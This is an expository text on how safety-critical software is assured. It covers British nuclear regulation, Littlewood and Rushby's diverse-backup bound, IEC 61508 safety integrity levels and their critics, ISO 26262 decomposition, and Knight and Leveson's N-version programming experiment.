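The Sizewell B assessment took about 250 person-years, or one person-year for every 400 lines of code. The Advisory Committee called recent British experience very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator had accepted. The effort did not satisfy everyone, and the British Computer Society sent the NII an open letter suggesting ways to reassure the society's members about the system. According to Hansard (1993), the NII thought the letter raised no safety issues that it was not already addressing.

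### The two-part rule

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the NII's successor, still work this way. Guidance for them in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) groups the evidence into two legs:

- **Production excellence** is evidence that the developers did good work at every stage. They should follow current standards, run a proper quality system, and test every function, and people who did not design the system should check that it meets its specification.
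- **Independent confidence-building** is evidence from a team with no ties to the suppliers. This team examines the finished software, and also checks how the suppliers developed and tested it.

The two legs cover different weaknesses, since careful developers can still produce a bad program and an outside team can miss a fault. But ONR treats them as related. If the outside team finds many faults, inspectors take this as a sign that production was poor, even if the developers have fixed them all.

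For software that has not been through this process, ONR usually limits the claim to a failure probability of about 0.3, so a safety case has to assume that the software will fail on roughly three demands in ten. With the full process, the best claim for any single computer-based safety system is a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who add up small amounts of credit for many minor computer systems. Operators should not claim a combined failure probability below about 10⁻¹ for these systems, because they might all contain the same mistake.

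Operators now also have to apply the rule to software that was not written for reactors, such as the software inside some off-the-shelf pressure sensors. Slides by EDF Energy (2024), which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, describe how it assesses such devices. It compares the manufacturer's methods with IEC 61508 and makes up for any gaps with extra work, such as testing individual modules. For the second leg, it can use independent evidence such as static analysis or records of prior use.

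### Littlewood and Rushby's result

The Sizewell B design left a theoretical question open. Under what conditions can anyone multiply the failure probabilities of two protection systems?

Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is not safe when both systems are complex. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the easy ones. Each then has an overall failure probability of 10⁻³, and multiplying these gives 10⁻⁶. But on a hard demand there is a one in 100 chance that both fail, so the true probability of both failing is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. When one system fails, the demand was probably hard, so the other system is more likely to fail too. To correct for this, an assessor would need to know how closely the demands that are hard for one system match those that are hard for the other, which is usually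 unknown.

Designers in some countries still multiplied the failure probabilities of two systems. By Welbourne's account, French designers claimed about 10⁻⁴ for one computer-based system and 10⁻² for a second, and treated the two as independent. Canadian designers did the same at Darlington with two computer systems at 10⁻⁴ each. The Advisory Committee's study group, which Littlewood chaired, thought claims of extremely high reliability on this basis were "not believable". It suggested that some plants might need a very simple backup, because only a very simple design could plausibly have no logical faults.

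Littlewood's *The use of proof in diversity arguments* turned this suggestion into a calculation, which he and Rushby later made more rigorous. The Sizewell B case prompted their work, but it came too late for the plant's licensing. They apply the probability of perfection only to the backup.

Let pA be the probability that the complex main system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the simple backup is imperfect. Either system can shut down the reactor, so the protection fails only if both fail. A perfect backup never fails, so

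P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails and backup is imperfect).

The two sides would be equal if an imperfect backup failed every time the main system did. This assumption is very pessimistic, but it means nobody has to estimate how often an imperfect backup would fail.

The right-hand side is simply pA × pB. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and is the same on every demand. Someone who already knows pA and learns that the backup has a fault somewhere has learned nothing about whether the main system will fail on this particular demand. Hence

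P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB.

The same step does not work for two complex systems, because each may fail on some demands and not on others, and the same demands may be hard for both.

In practice nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and this lets dependence back in. Suppose the main system fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needed. An assessor would then start to doubt the backup too, since the same misunderstanding may have gone into its requirements. Littlewood and Rushby handle such doubts with a third number, C, the probability that some common cause affects both systems. They assume that the protection will certainly fail if there is one. The limit becomes

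P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB,

where pA and pB are now the assessor's estimates if there is no common cause.

| Common cause (C) | Main system fails (pA) | Backup imperfect (pB) | Limit for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first row is Littlewood and Rushby's example, with the 10⁻³ that Sizewell B's software had to meet. In the second row both systems are much better, but the total only halves because nearly all of what remains is common-cause failure. With C at 10⁻⁵, the total cannot reach Welbourne's 10⁻⁷, however good the two systems are.

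Littlewood and Rushby think the true chance of a common cause could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷, as in the last row. They use 10⁻⁵ because it matches British limits on such claims and allows for other links between an assessor's doubts about the two systems. They accept that this may be too crude for the most demanding applications. Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, does not need C. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%.

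The weakest number is probably pB. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience estimating it, and say they chose 10⁻² to be very conservative. The claim is also fragile, because a single fault found in final testing disproves perfection and means replacing the whole backup. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" backup, one that might fail but so rarely that it makes no practical difference.

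### The UK EPR and Hinkley Point C

The next design that British regulators assessed, the UK EPR, suggests that Sizewell B was not a one-off compromise for the first British reactor with software in this role. The UK EPR was a version of a reactor by the French companies EDF and AREVA. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the regulator raised a formal issue about the arrangement of the design's control systems on 16 April 2009. The revision history of the reactor's safety report, published by EDF Energy, shows that the designers added a "Non-Computerised Safety System" after the June 2009 version.

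The main protection system runs on a computer platform called TELEPERM XS. The backup uses a separate, non-computerised platform, UNICORN, according to EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation*. This fits ONR's current guidance that if the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one system is computer-based, another should not be.

A second system with different electronics adds little protection if it relies on the same measurement or pump as the first. ONR therefore also required EDF and AREVA to show that the plant had different ways of dealing with each frequent fault, which is known as functional diversity. In some cases the companies had to change the design of the protection system.

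EDF is now building two of these reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, and the regulator's questions about how the software is produced also cover the developers' tools. In 2020 and 2021 the project's owner wanted to change the tool that turns written requirements into logic for the protection software. ONR held seven meetings about the change before agreeing to it. ONR (2022) then inspected how the project was using the new tool. A mistake in such a tool could put the same fault into many functions, and later checks might not catch it if they started from the tool's output.

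The rule can also allow for a weak first leg, at least at the design stage. In its assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, ONR found significant shortfalls in the production excellence of the main computer platform. It accepted the designers' programme of work to address them and judged that a hardware-based secondary system provided enough diversity.

How much evidence each leg should provide is still unsettled. Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, writes that his company, Adelard, is leading research for the industry on how to balance the two legs. He was responding to a government taskforce that had found British nuclear regulation unnecessarily slow and costly. He agrees with some of its criticisms but thinks the biggest realistic saving would come from building several reactors to one design, so that the regulator licenses it only once.

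### A safe state that a simple device can reach

The method suits reactors because a reactor has a safe state and a simple device can put it in that state. Comparing a few measurements with fixed limits is enough to detect the frequent faults, and the main response is to drop the control rods. A backup that can act alone can also act by mistake, so each extra system adds needless shutdowns, which cost money but are seldom dangerous.

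For aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, Littlewood and Rushby consider a simple monitor that watches a complex system and hands over to something else when it detects trouble. Aircraft guidelines already allow this, and suggest that a Level C system with a Level A monitor can do a Level A job. Choosing what to monitor is difficult. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so even a flawless implementation of that specification would have done the same.

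Littlewood and Rushby's derivation does not depend on how the main system was built, so that system could be a learned policy if someone had measured how often it fails on a realistic mix of demands. Providing a simple backup is harder. A driverless car can brake to a halt, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than driving on, and recognising an obstacle takes far more than comparing a reading with a limit. For a language model, refusing to answer may be a safe state, but no simple sensor can detect whether an answer is dangerous. A second learned model could be used to judge that, but it would be another complex system, and its failure probability could not simply be multiplied by the first one's.

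## IEC 61508: safety integrity levels for software in any industry

Assessing Sizewell B's software took about 250 person-years. The owner of a reactor could pay for that much work, but the maker of a boiler controller, whose software also protected people, could not. IEC 61508 gives companies in all industries a common scheme. Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. They then calculate whether the hardware is reliable enough for that level. They choose the software's development and checking techniques from tables, without calculating its reliability.

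### From a British booklet to an international standard

For many years refineries used computers for control but not for protection, which they left to relief valves and relays. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expected this to change, and published a booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981 and full guidelines on programmable systems in 1987. Brazendale (1995), of the HSE, writes in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that readers of the guidelines wanted a standard for all industries. An IEC task group had begun studying the idea in the mid-1980s, and two IEC working groups then wrote the standard. They could also draw on guidelines from British equipment users and American chemical engineers, which Easton (2024) lists among the standard's forerunners in *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world*.

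Early computer installations had often gone badly. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), an article based on a draft of the standard, mentions poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, and documents that did not match what was in the plant.

The HSE also analysed 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. In 15 of them the main cause was the specification, and in seven it was a change made after the plant started up. Only five came from design and implementation. Brazendale admits the sample is too small to be statistically significant, but says studies of software had also traced most faults to specification errors.

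A gas valve at a chemical plant once opened unexpectedly, rupturing a vent line and releasing noxious gas. Someone had left out a ground connection during installation, so the electronic card driving the valve responded to commands meant for a different card. The fault had been there for six years before a particular combination of plant conditions revealed it. This was a systematic hardware failure, which data on how often cards wear out would not have predicted.

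Because mistakes could enter at any stage, the drafters built the standard around a safety life cycle. It starts with the first concept of the plant, continues through hazard analysis, design, installation and later changes, and ends with decommissioning. Bell and Smith (1990), in *An overview of IEC draft standard*, describe an early draft that already included this life cycle, as well as integrity levels for both systems and software.

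In July 1995 the IEC was ready to send a seven-part draft, then numbered IEC 1508, to its national committees. Brazendale expected final publication in 1996 and 1997, but the first edition came out between 1998 and 2000. It raised awareness of functional safety but also created problems, and Foord, Gulland and Howard credit the second edition, published in 2010, with fixing many of them. The IEC dates the software part of that edition to 30 April 2010. A third edition should follow in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

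Other committees have written versions for particular industries, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery.

### The four levels

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

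The first column of figures is for systems that act only in an emergency, such as the valve that shuts off a subsea oil well. The second is for systems that work all the time or very often, such as a car's brakes. According to Abrahamsen (2010), a system counts as low demand, and so belongs in the first column, if it has to act no more than once a year and no more than twice for each proof test (a test meant to reveal hidden faults).

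The two columns imply similar rates of dangerous failure for a system that faces one demand a year, because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. A shutdown system that fails on one in ten of those demands will fail dangerously about once in ten years, or about 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is the upper limit for SIL 1 in the second column.

The lowest failure rates in the table are also the lowest that anyone may claim for a single safety system. In the final draft of the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), they are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Brazendale says the drafters saw a great danger in "the numbers game", because common-cause and other systematic failures limit what a real system can achieve. Even so, the per-demand limit permits claims of a failure rate ten times lower than the 10⁻⁴ that British nuclear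 inspectors allow for a computer-based system.

### How a hazard gets its level

In a hypothetical chemical plant, the ordinary pressure control on a vessel fails about once in five years (0.2 times a year) in a way that would burst the vessel if nothing intervened. A relief valve should release the pressure, but it fails one time in ten. The company and its regulator will tolerate at most one burst in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year). How reliable must an automatic shutdown system be to meet that limit?

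With only the relief valve, the vessel would burst

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a year,

or once in 50 years. If the shutdown system fails with probability p when called upon, the rate falls to 0.02 × p. Therefore

p ≤ 10⁻⁵ / 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

The shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 2,000. This failure probability is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the function is SIL 3. IEC gives the same rule as a formula that divides the tolerable frequency by the frequency without the new protection.

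The safety integrity level is less precise than the calculation. A system with a failure probability just under 10⁻³ is also SIL 3, but it would let the vessel burst almost once in 50,000 years, nearly twice the tolerable rate. The engineers therefore have to keep the calculated failure probability as well as the level.

Without the relief valve, the shutdown system would need a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4. But the engineers may multiply by 0.1 for the valve only if it and the shutdown system are unlikely to fail together. If sticky deposits can block both the valve and the pipe to the pressure sensor, the true risk could be much higher. According to Brazendale, the 1995 draft therefore let designers combine the levels of different kinds of protection only if they had functional diversity, which ONR later required of the UK EPR.

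The figure of 0.2 also needs support. Otherwise, a company could appear to eliminate the risk just by claiming that its ordinary control system almost never fails. The 1995 draft barred companies from claiming a rate below one failure in ten years unless they also developed the control system to the standard.

The standard does not supply the tolerable rate. Brazendale calls that a legal question, and IEC leaves it to discussion between regulators, the companies that create the risk and the people exposed to it. Companies without a figure can use a risk graph. They choose a category for how bad the accident would be, how much time people spend in the danger zone, whether they could escape, and how likely the event is, and the graph gives a SIL. This is quicker, but somebody still has to decide what the categories mean for a particular industry, and a careless choice can change the SIL by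 a whole level.

### Where the numbers stop

Engineers next divide the allowed 5 × 10⁻⁴ among the sensor, the computer and the shut-off valve. For random failures this is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the shut-off valve sticks open about once in a million hours and nobody notices until the next proof test. If tests are T hours apart, a valve that has stuck will on average have been stuck for T/2 hours by the time of the test. The chance that it is stuck when an emergency comes is therefore about

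λT / 2,

where λ is the failure rate. With a test once a year, this is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³, nearly nine times too much. With a test once a month it falls to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, which fits but leaves little for the sensor and computer. The engineers could also fit a second valve.

Neither remedy works on a mistake in the program, because monthly tests would repeat the same few inputs and a second computer running the same program would make the same mistake. The IEC accepts that the average rate of systematic failures can sometimes be estimated, but says their distribution is hard to predict. It leaves engineers to judge which techniques will best reduce the uncertainty. As with DO-178, assurance rested on procedures because no method of quantifying software failures was widely accepted, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia.

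The 2010 edition calls the result of these procedures systematic capability. It is a measure, from SC 1 to SC 4, of the confidence that a component is well enough protected against systematic failures for a given SIL (definition quoted in training slides by Silmetric, 2014). *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) calls it a "non-numerical quality". A component normally needs at least SC 3 to be used in a SIL 3 function.

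The shutdown system in the example therefore needs hardware with a calculated failure probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ and software that meets SC 3. The failure calculation contains no term for the software, so it gives the same result as if the software never failed.

### The technique tables

Developers earn a systematic capability mainly by using recommended techniques, though the standard also has a route for components with a long record of use. The tables give each technique a rating at each level. These rows come from the December 1997 final draft of the IEC software part:

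| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the size of each program module | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Design and coding standards | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis (studying code without running it) | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Testing on random inputs to estimate reliability | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof that the code meets its specification | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
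| Revalidating the complete system after a change | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence to correct faults | No recommendation | Not recommended |

Developers can leave out even a "highly recommended" technique, but they have to explain why during safety planning and agree the reason with the assessor. They have to do the same if they use a technique rated "not recommended".

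Some entries are also alternatives, and developers need only one of them. For detailed design at SIL 4, the draft highly recommends formal methods, which describe a program mathematically, but it lists them as an alternative to structured methods, such as systematic diagrams of a program's parts. It highly recommends structured methods even at SIL 1, so on a literal reading, a SIL 4 project could satisfy this entry with the same design method as a SIL 1 project.

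A note in the draft warns that choosing techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity. An assessor should also consider whether the techniques suit the problem and whether the developers fully understand them. The draft gives no formula for combining techniques, explaining that too many other factors affect the result.

Ladkin nevertheless finds the method "check-boxy". A form can record that a team used formal methods without recording how, why or on which part of the program. The 2010 edition partly answers this objection with an informal scale of rigour, which The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023) reproduces. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, tests based on the developers' judgement can be enough. At SIL 3, developers should where possible use objective criteria, such as how much of the code the tests cover. At SIL 4,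 they should use the most rigorous form available, which may be a proof. This part of the standard is guidance, not a requirement.

The level also affects who assesses the work. At SIL 1 the assessor can be a colleague who did not take part in it. At SIL 4 the assessor should come from a separate organization, or from a part of the company with its own management and resources.

As with MC/DC, engineers can apply the techniques in many of the rows to the code that runs a learned policy, but not to its weights. SIL allocation is easier to carry over, because p in the vessel calculation could be the failure probability of anything, including a learned policy, though someone would still have to measure it.

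### Bishop's criticism

Bishop (2005) argued in *SILs and Software* that the standard used one label for two different things. The HSE had introduced integrity levels because it thought nobody could treat software failures as probabilities. From early on, a level stated how well the whole safety function had to avoid failures from systematic faults and indicated which software development methods were appropriate. IEC 61508 then attached failure rates to the same levels, so readers could easily infer that the methods listed for SIL 3 would produce software with a SIL 3 failure rate.

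Bishop saw no technical basis for inferring a failure rate from compliance with the standard's tables. He thought the techniques might at best achieve a certain rate on average, and nobody could be sure that a particular project had done so. Some people still claimed the rate on compliance alone, which he called an abuse of the standard.

The tables in IEC 61508 recommend the same techniques for a program of 1,000 lines as for one of a million. Good commercial practice leaves about three faults per 1,000 lines of code, according to Bishop, so the same techniques would leave about three faults in the smaller program and 3,000 in the larger.

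Bishop proposed connecting techniques to failure rates through the number of faults left in the program. He used a result that he and his colleague Bloomfield had published in 1996. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate r per hour, and programmers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives T hours of testing is e^(−rT), so the failure rate it can be expected to contribute afterwards is

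r × e^(−rT).

Frequent faults contribute little because testing almost always finds them. Rare faults also contribute little, because they seldom cause a failure. After 10,000 hours of testing, the figures are:

| The fault causes a failure about every | Chance that it survives testing | Expected contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
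| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in the length of the test. Its contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If the program had N faults when the test began, the failure rate afterwards is at most

N / (eT).

This is useful because it requires no knowledge of how often each fault causes a failure, but it requires a good estimate of N and testing on the same mix of inputs as in real use. It also assumes that repairs do not introduce new faults, the assumption Littlewood objected to in reliability growth models.

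Bishop then rearranged the formula to find how many dangerous faults each level could allow after 10,000 hours of testing. SIL 1 allows 0.27 faults, which makes sense as an average over many programs. Bishop interpreted this as a probability of perfection, meaning that a SIL 1 program would need about a 73% chance of having no dangerous faults. The required probability rises to 97.3% for SIL 2, 99.73% for SIL 3 and 99.97% for SIL 4.

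Each safety integrity level allows a tenth as many dangerous faults as the level below. Its techniques therefore need to deliver a tenfold improvement over the previous level's, but the standard's tables contain no evidence that they do.

### A SIL 1 project of 200,000 lines

Bishop tried the formula on a real safety-related system, which he did not name. Its developers had followed a process that complied with SIL 1, written 200,000 lines of code and found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop used the rate at which they were still finding faults to estimate that 20 to 40 remained when operational testing began, including one or two dangerous ones. He considered the results fairly typical of SIL 1 projects.

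That testing lasted 1,060 hours. With two dangerous faults, the formula gives an average time between dangerous failures of at least

e × 1,060 / 2 ≈ 1,440 hours,

and with one it gives 2,880 hours. In continuous operation, SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours. The project's software was therefore 35 to 70 times short of the lowest level in the standard, although its developers had followed a process for that level.

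These are worst-case figures, so the true failure rate could be lower. But Bishop cites empirical arguments that it is unlikely to be less than about a tenth of the worst-case rate. Even at a tenth, the software would average 14,400 to 28,800 hours between dangerous failures, still far below 100,000.

The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Seven more faults appeared, and failures of any kind occurred about once every 430 hours, compared with a worst-case prediction of once every 72 to 144 hours. This supports the formula as a cautious estimate. It is weaker evidence about dangerous failures, because showing SIL 1 with 95% confidence would take a hundred times as many hours without one. Bishop also estimated about 14,000 hours between dangerous failures by assuming that 3% of failures were dangerous, the same share as among the faults, but he called that assumption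 unjustifiable.

A smaller program would have done much better. Bishop expected a 10,000-line program developed with the same process to contain about 40 faults during development, one of them dangerous, and to be released with about 0.05 dangerous faults on average. It would meet SIL 1 after 10,000 hours of testing, but would fall slightly short of it after 1,060 hours, the amount of testing in the real project.

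This project shows that a team can follow the process for a level without any good reason to believe that the software meets that level's failure rate. However, a single project cannot establish how well the techniques work in general, and the estimate of dangerous faults is rough.

Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, points out that testing cannot in practice show that software meets even the SIL 1 failure rate, since 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a failure. Some companies have decades of data on the quality of their code, but their results also depend on their culture and on keeping experienced staff, so the data cannot show what the methods achieve alone. Ladkin wrote that many people, including himself, found it "disastrous" that the standard's software part required no demonstration of any property of the finished program.

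### What the levels are good for

Defenders can reply that IEC 61508 was never meant to guarantee a failure rate for software. Even Ladkin, a critic of the tables, says the standard deliberately leaves out probabilities for systematic failures because the subject is controversial. On this view, reading SC 3 as a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is a mistake.

The first edition made that misunderstanding easy. It gave software its own SILs, which the standard defined by the rate of dangerous failures the software caused, as Ladkin noted in his earlier criticism. The 2010 edition grades techniques by systematic capability instead. This is more honest, but the target for the whole safety function still includes failures caused by software, since the vessel bursts whether the valve sticks or the program is wrong. Nobody can know whether the function meets 5 × 10⁻⁴ without a failure rate for the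 program.

Even without a number, the levels help companies decide where to put their effort. A company cannot prove every program correct, so it makes sense to put more work into an emergency shutdown than into a maintenance display. For this purpose the techniques only have to be ranked in roughly the right order. The IEC draft states only that, all else being equal, highly recommended techniques prevent or control more faults than recommended ones. Bishop agreed that higher levels justified more rigour to some degree, because they require far fewer faults.

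Ladkin also thinks "the general idea is sort of right". His example is SPARK, a programming language designed to let developers prove things about their programs. He would trust a program written carefully in SPARK and translated by verified tools more than one from an arbitrary contractor whose work nobody checked. The British company Praxis, which relies heavily on such methods, has demonstrated error rates up to 100 times lower than the usual rate for safety-critical industrial code. Ladkin puts that usual rate at one to three errors per 1,000 lines.

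Protection outside the software can also make up for a poor failure rate. Bishop's project missed the SIL 1 rate by a wide margin but still met its actual safety requirements, because other measures prevented most of the consequences of a dangerous failure. In the vessel example, the relief valve still works nine times out of ten when the shutdown program fails. This is a good reason to accept such software, but the safety comes from the other protection rather than from the SIL 1 process.

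Both critics wanted lower levels that software could realistically meet. Bishop suggested starting at 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour instead of 10⁻⁵. Ladkin proposed the same starting point, with further levels at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. Developers would have to demonstrate all three by testing. The first would require 3,000 failure-free hours for 95% confidence. For anything better than 10⁻⁵, Ladkin wanted the full test for that level and rigorous evidence that the software was correct. Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward proposed replacing the technique tables with a scheme that used reasoned principles to choose checks.

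The basic scheme has survived these proposals. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) still give the same bands for failure on demand and teach students to fill in the tables. They also describe many of the techniques in the standard's catalogue as outdated.

### Splitting a requirement between components

Bishop also complained that designers got no credit for using two different shutdown systems. The software in each still had to meet the level of the whole function, even though a single fault in one would not disable the protection. The 2010 edition gives limited credit. According to *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a page by the safety consultancy Kenexis, two sufficiently independent SC 2 components can together count as SC 3 if the function fails only when both have systematic faults at the same time. Designers cannot repeat the step to reach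 SC 4 by adding more SC 2 components.

ISO 26262, the adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Engineers choose the level based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. They can then split a requirement between independent components. A level D requirement can become two at level B, or one at C and one at A. A level C requirement can become one at B and one at A, and a level B requirement can become two at A.

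A motor that locks the steering column when a car is parked must never lock it while the car is moving, and this requirement might be ASIL D. The designers could have one controller decide when to lock, and a second cut the motor's power whenever the car is moving. Each controller could then be developed to level B, because the steering would lock while the car is moving only if both went wrong. The engineers write the level as B(D) to show that it came from a level D requirement, and they still have to integrate and test the pair to level D. The numerical targets for random hardware failures do not change.

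The split depends on an argument that no single cause can defeat both controllers, not on a probability calculation. If both take the car's speed from the same sensor, for example, a false reading of zero would make both allow the lock. The designers would then have to develop the speed measurement to level D, or give the second controller its own way to detect that the car is moving.

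## Diverse redundancy: independently written programs and independently trained models

Two copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so they cannot serve as the independent channels that a split requirement needs. Two programs written by separate teams might serve, and if they failed independently, two that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million. Testers could support that figure with about 3,000 failure-free demands on each channel, instead of three million on the pair.

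Diverse redundancy means using several differently built channels for one function so that they are unlikely to fail together. Its best-known form in software is N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his colleague Chen proposed in the 1970s. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs all run on the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority output.

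Some advocates of multi-version programming expected it to save money, since each version could be less reliable and need less testing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that one advocate suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Butler and Finelli show how much the calculated reliability of redundant software depends on assuming that its versions fail independently. Suppose three versions run once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that two or more will fail on the same run within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

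### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections, check 15 conditions (such as whether the reflections fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decide whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, so Knight and Leveson could clear up ambiguities in the specification before they started.

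The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any books or experts. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the versions.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 output values with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and if such events came every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

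The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. On average, a program failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

If the versions failed independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input would be

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

where p₁ to p₂₇ are their individual failure rates. A similar calculation gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails. Two or more then fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs.

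More than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs far more often than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs altogether, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them.

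About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. This mistake caused two of their programs to fail 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

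Knight and Leveson suggested that these faults may have survived because compilers and tests catch individual slips but miss mistakes that come from a difficulty in the problem itself. They did not blame the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

### The objections and the reply

Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

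The critics mainly complained that the students had followed a "casual programming process" rather than real N-version programming, which needed strict rules for specification, isolation and communication. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition and had isolated the programmers at least as well as UCLA had. Their versions were also better than those in UCLA's published experiments. In Kelly's experiment, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, compared with 0.07% in theirs, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

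Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests served only to select programs for the experiment. More testing might not have helped much, because Shimeall and Leveson had found in a study of eight versions that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. People who write tests may well overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

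The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment with six versions, in which only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson thought this was the wrong thing to count, because in their own experiment faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of different programs, often caused failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for statistical independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long, compared with their six, and prescribed so many of the algorithms that they considered the resulting designs practically identical.

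Joseph also objected, with some justification, that Knight and Leveson counted a voted system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. He argued that only matching errors make the system produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is true of a flight control system, but where stopping is safe, a disagreement between versions is a useful warning.

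A replication organized by NASA did more than any of these replies to settle the main question. It used 20 versions from four universities and a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed the results, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

Voting did reduce failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never concluded that it was useless. On average, a set of three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single version, which is about 17 times better. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.0001%, so the improvement was far smaller than the theory predicted. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

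### Why separate authors still fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained how programs written in complete isolation from each other can still fail together.

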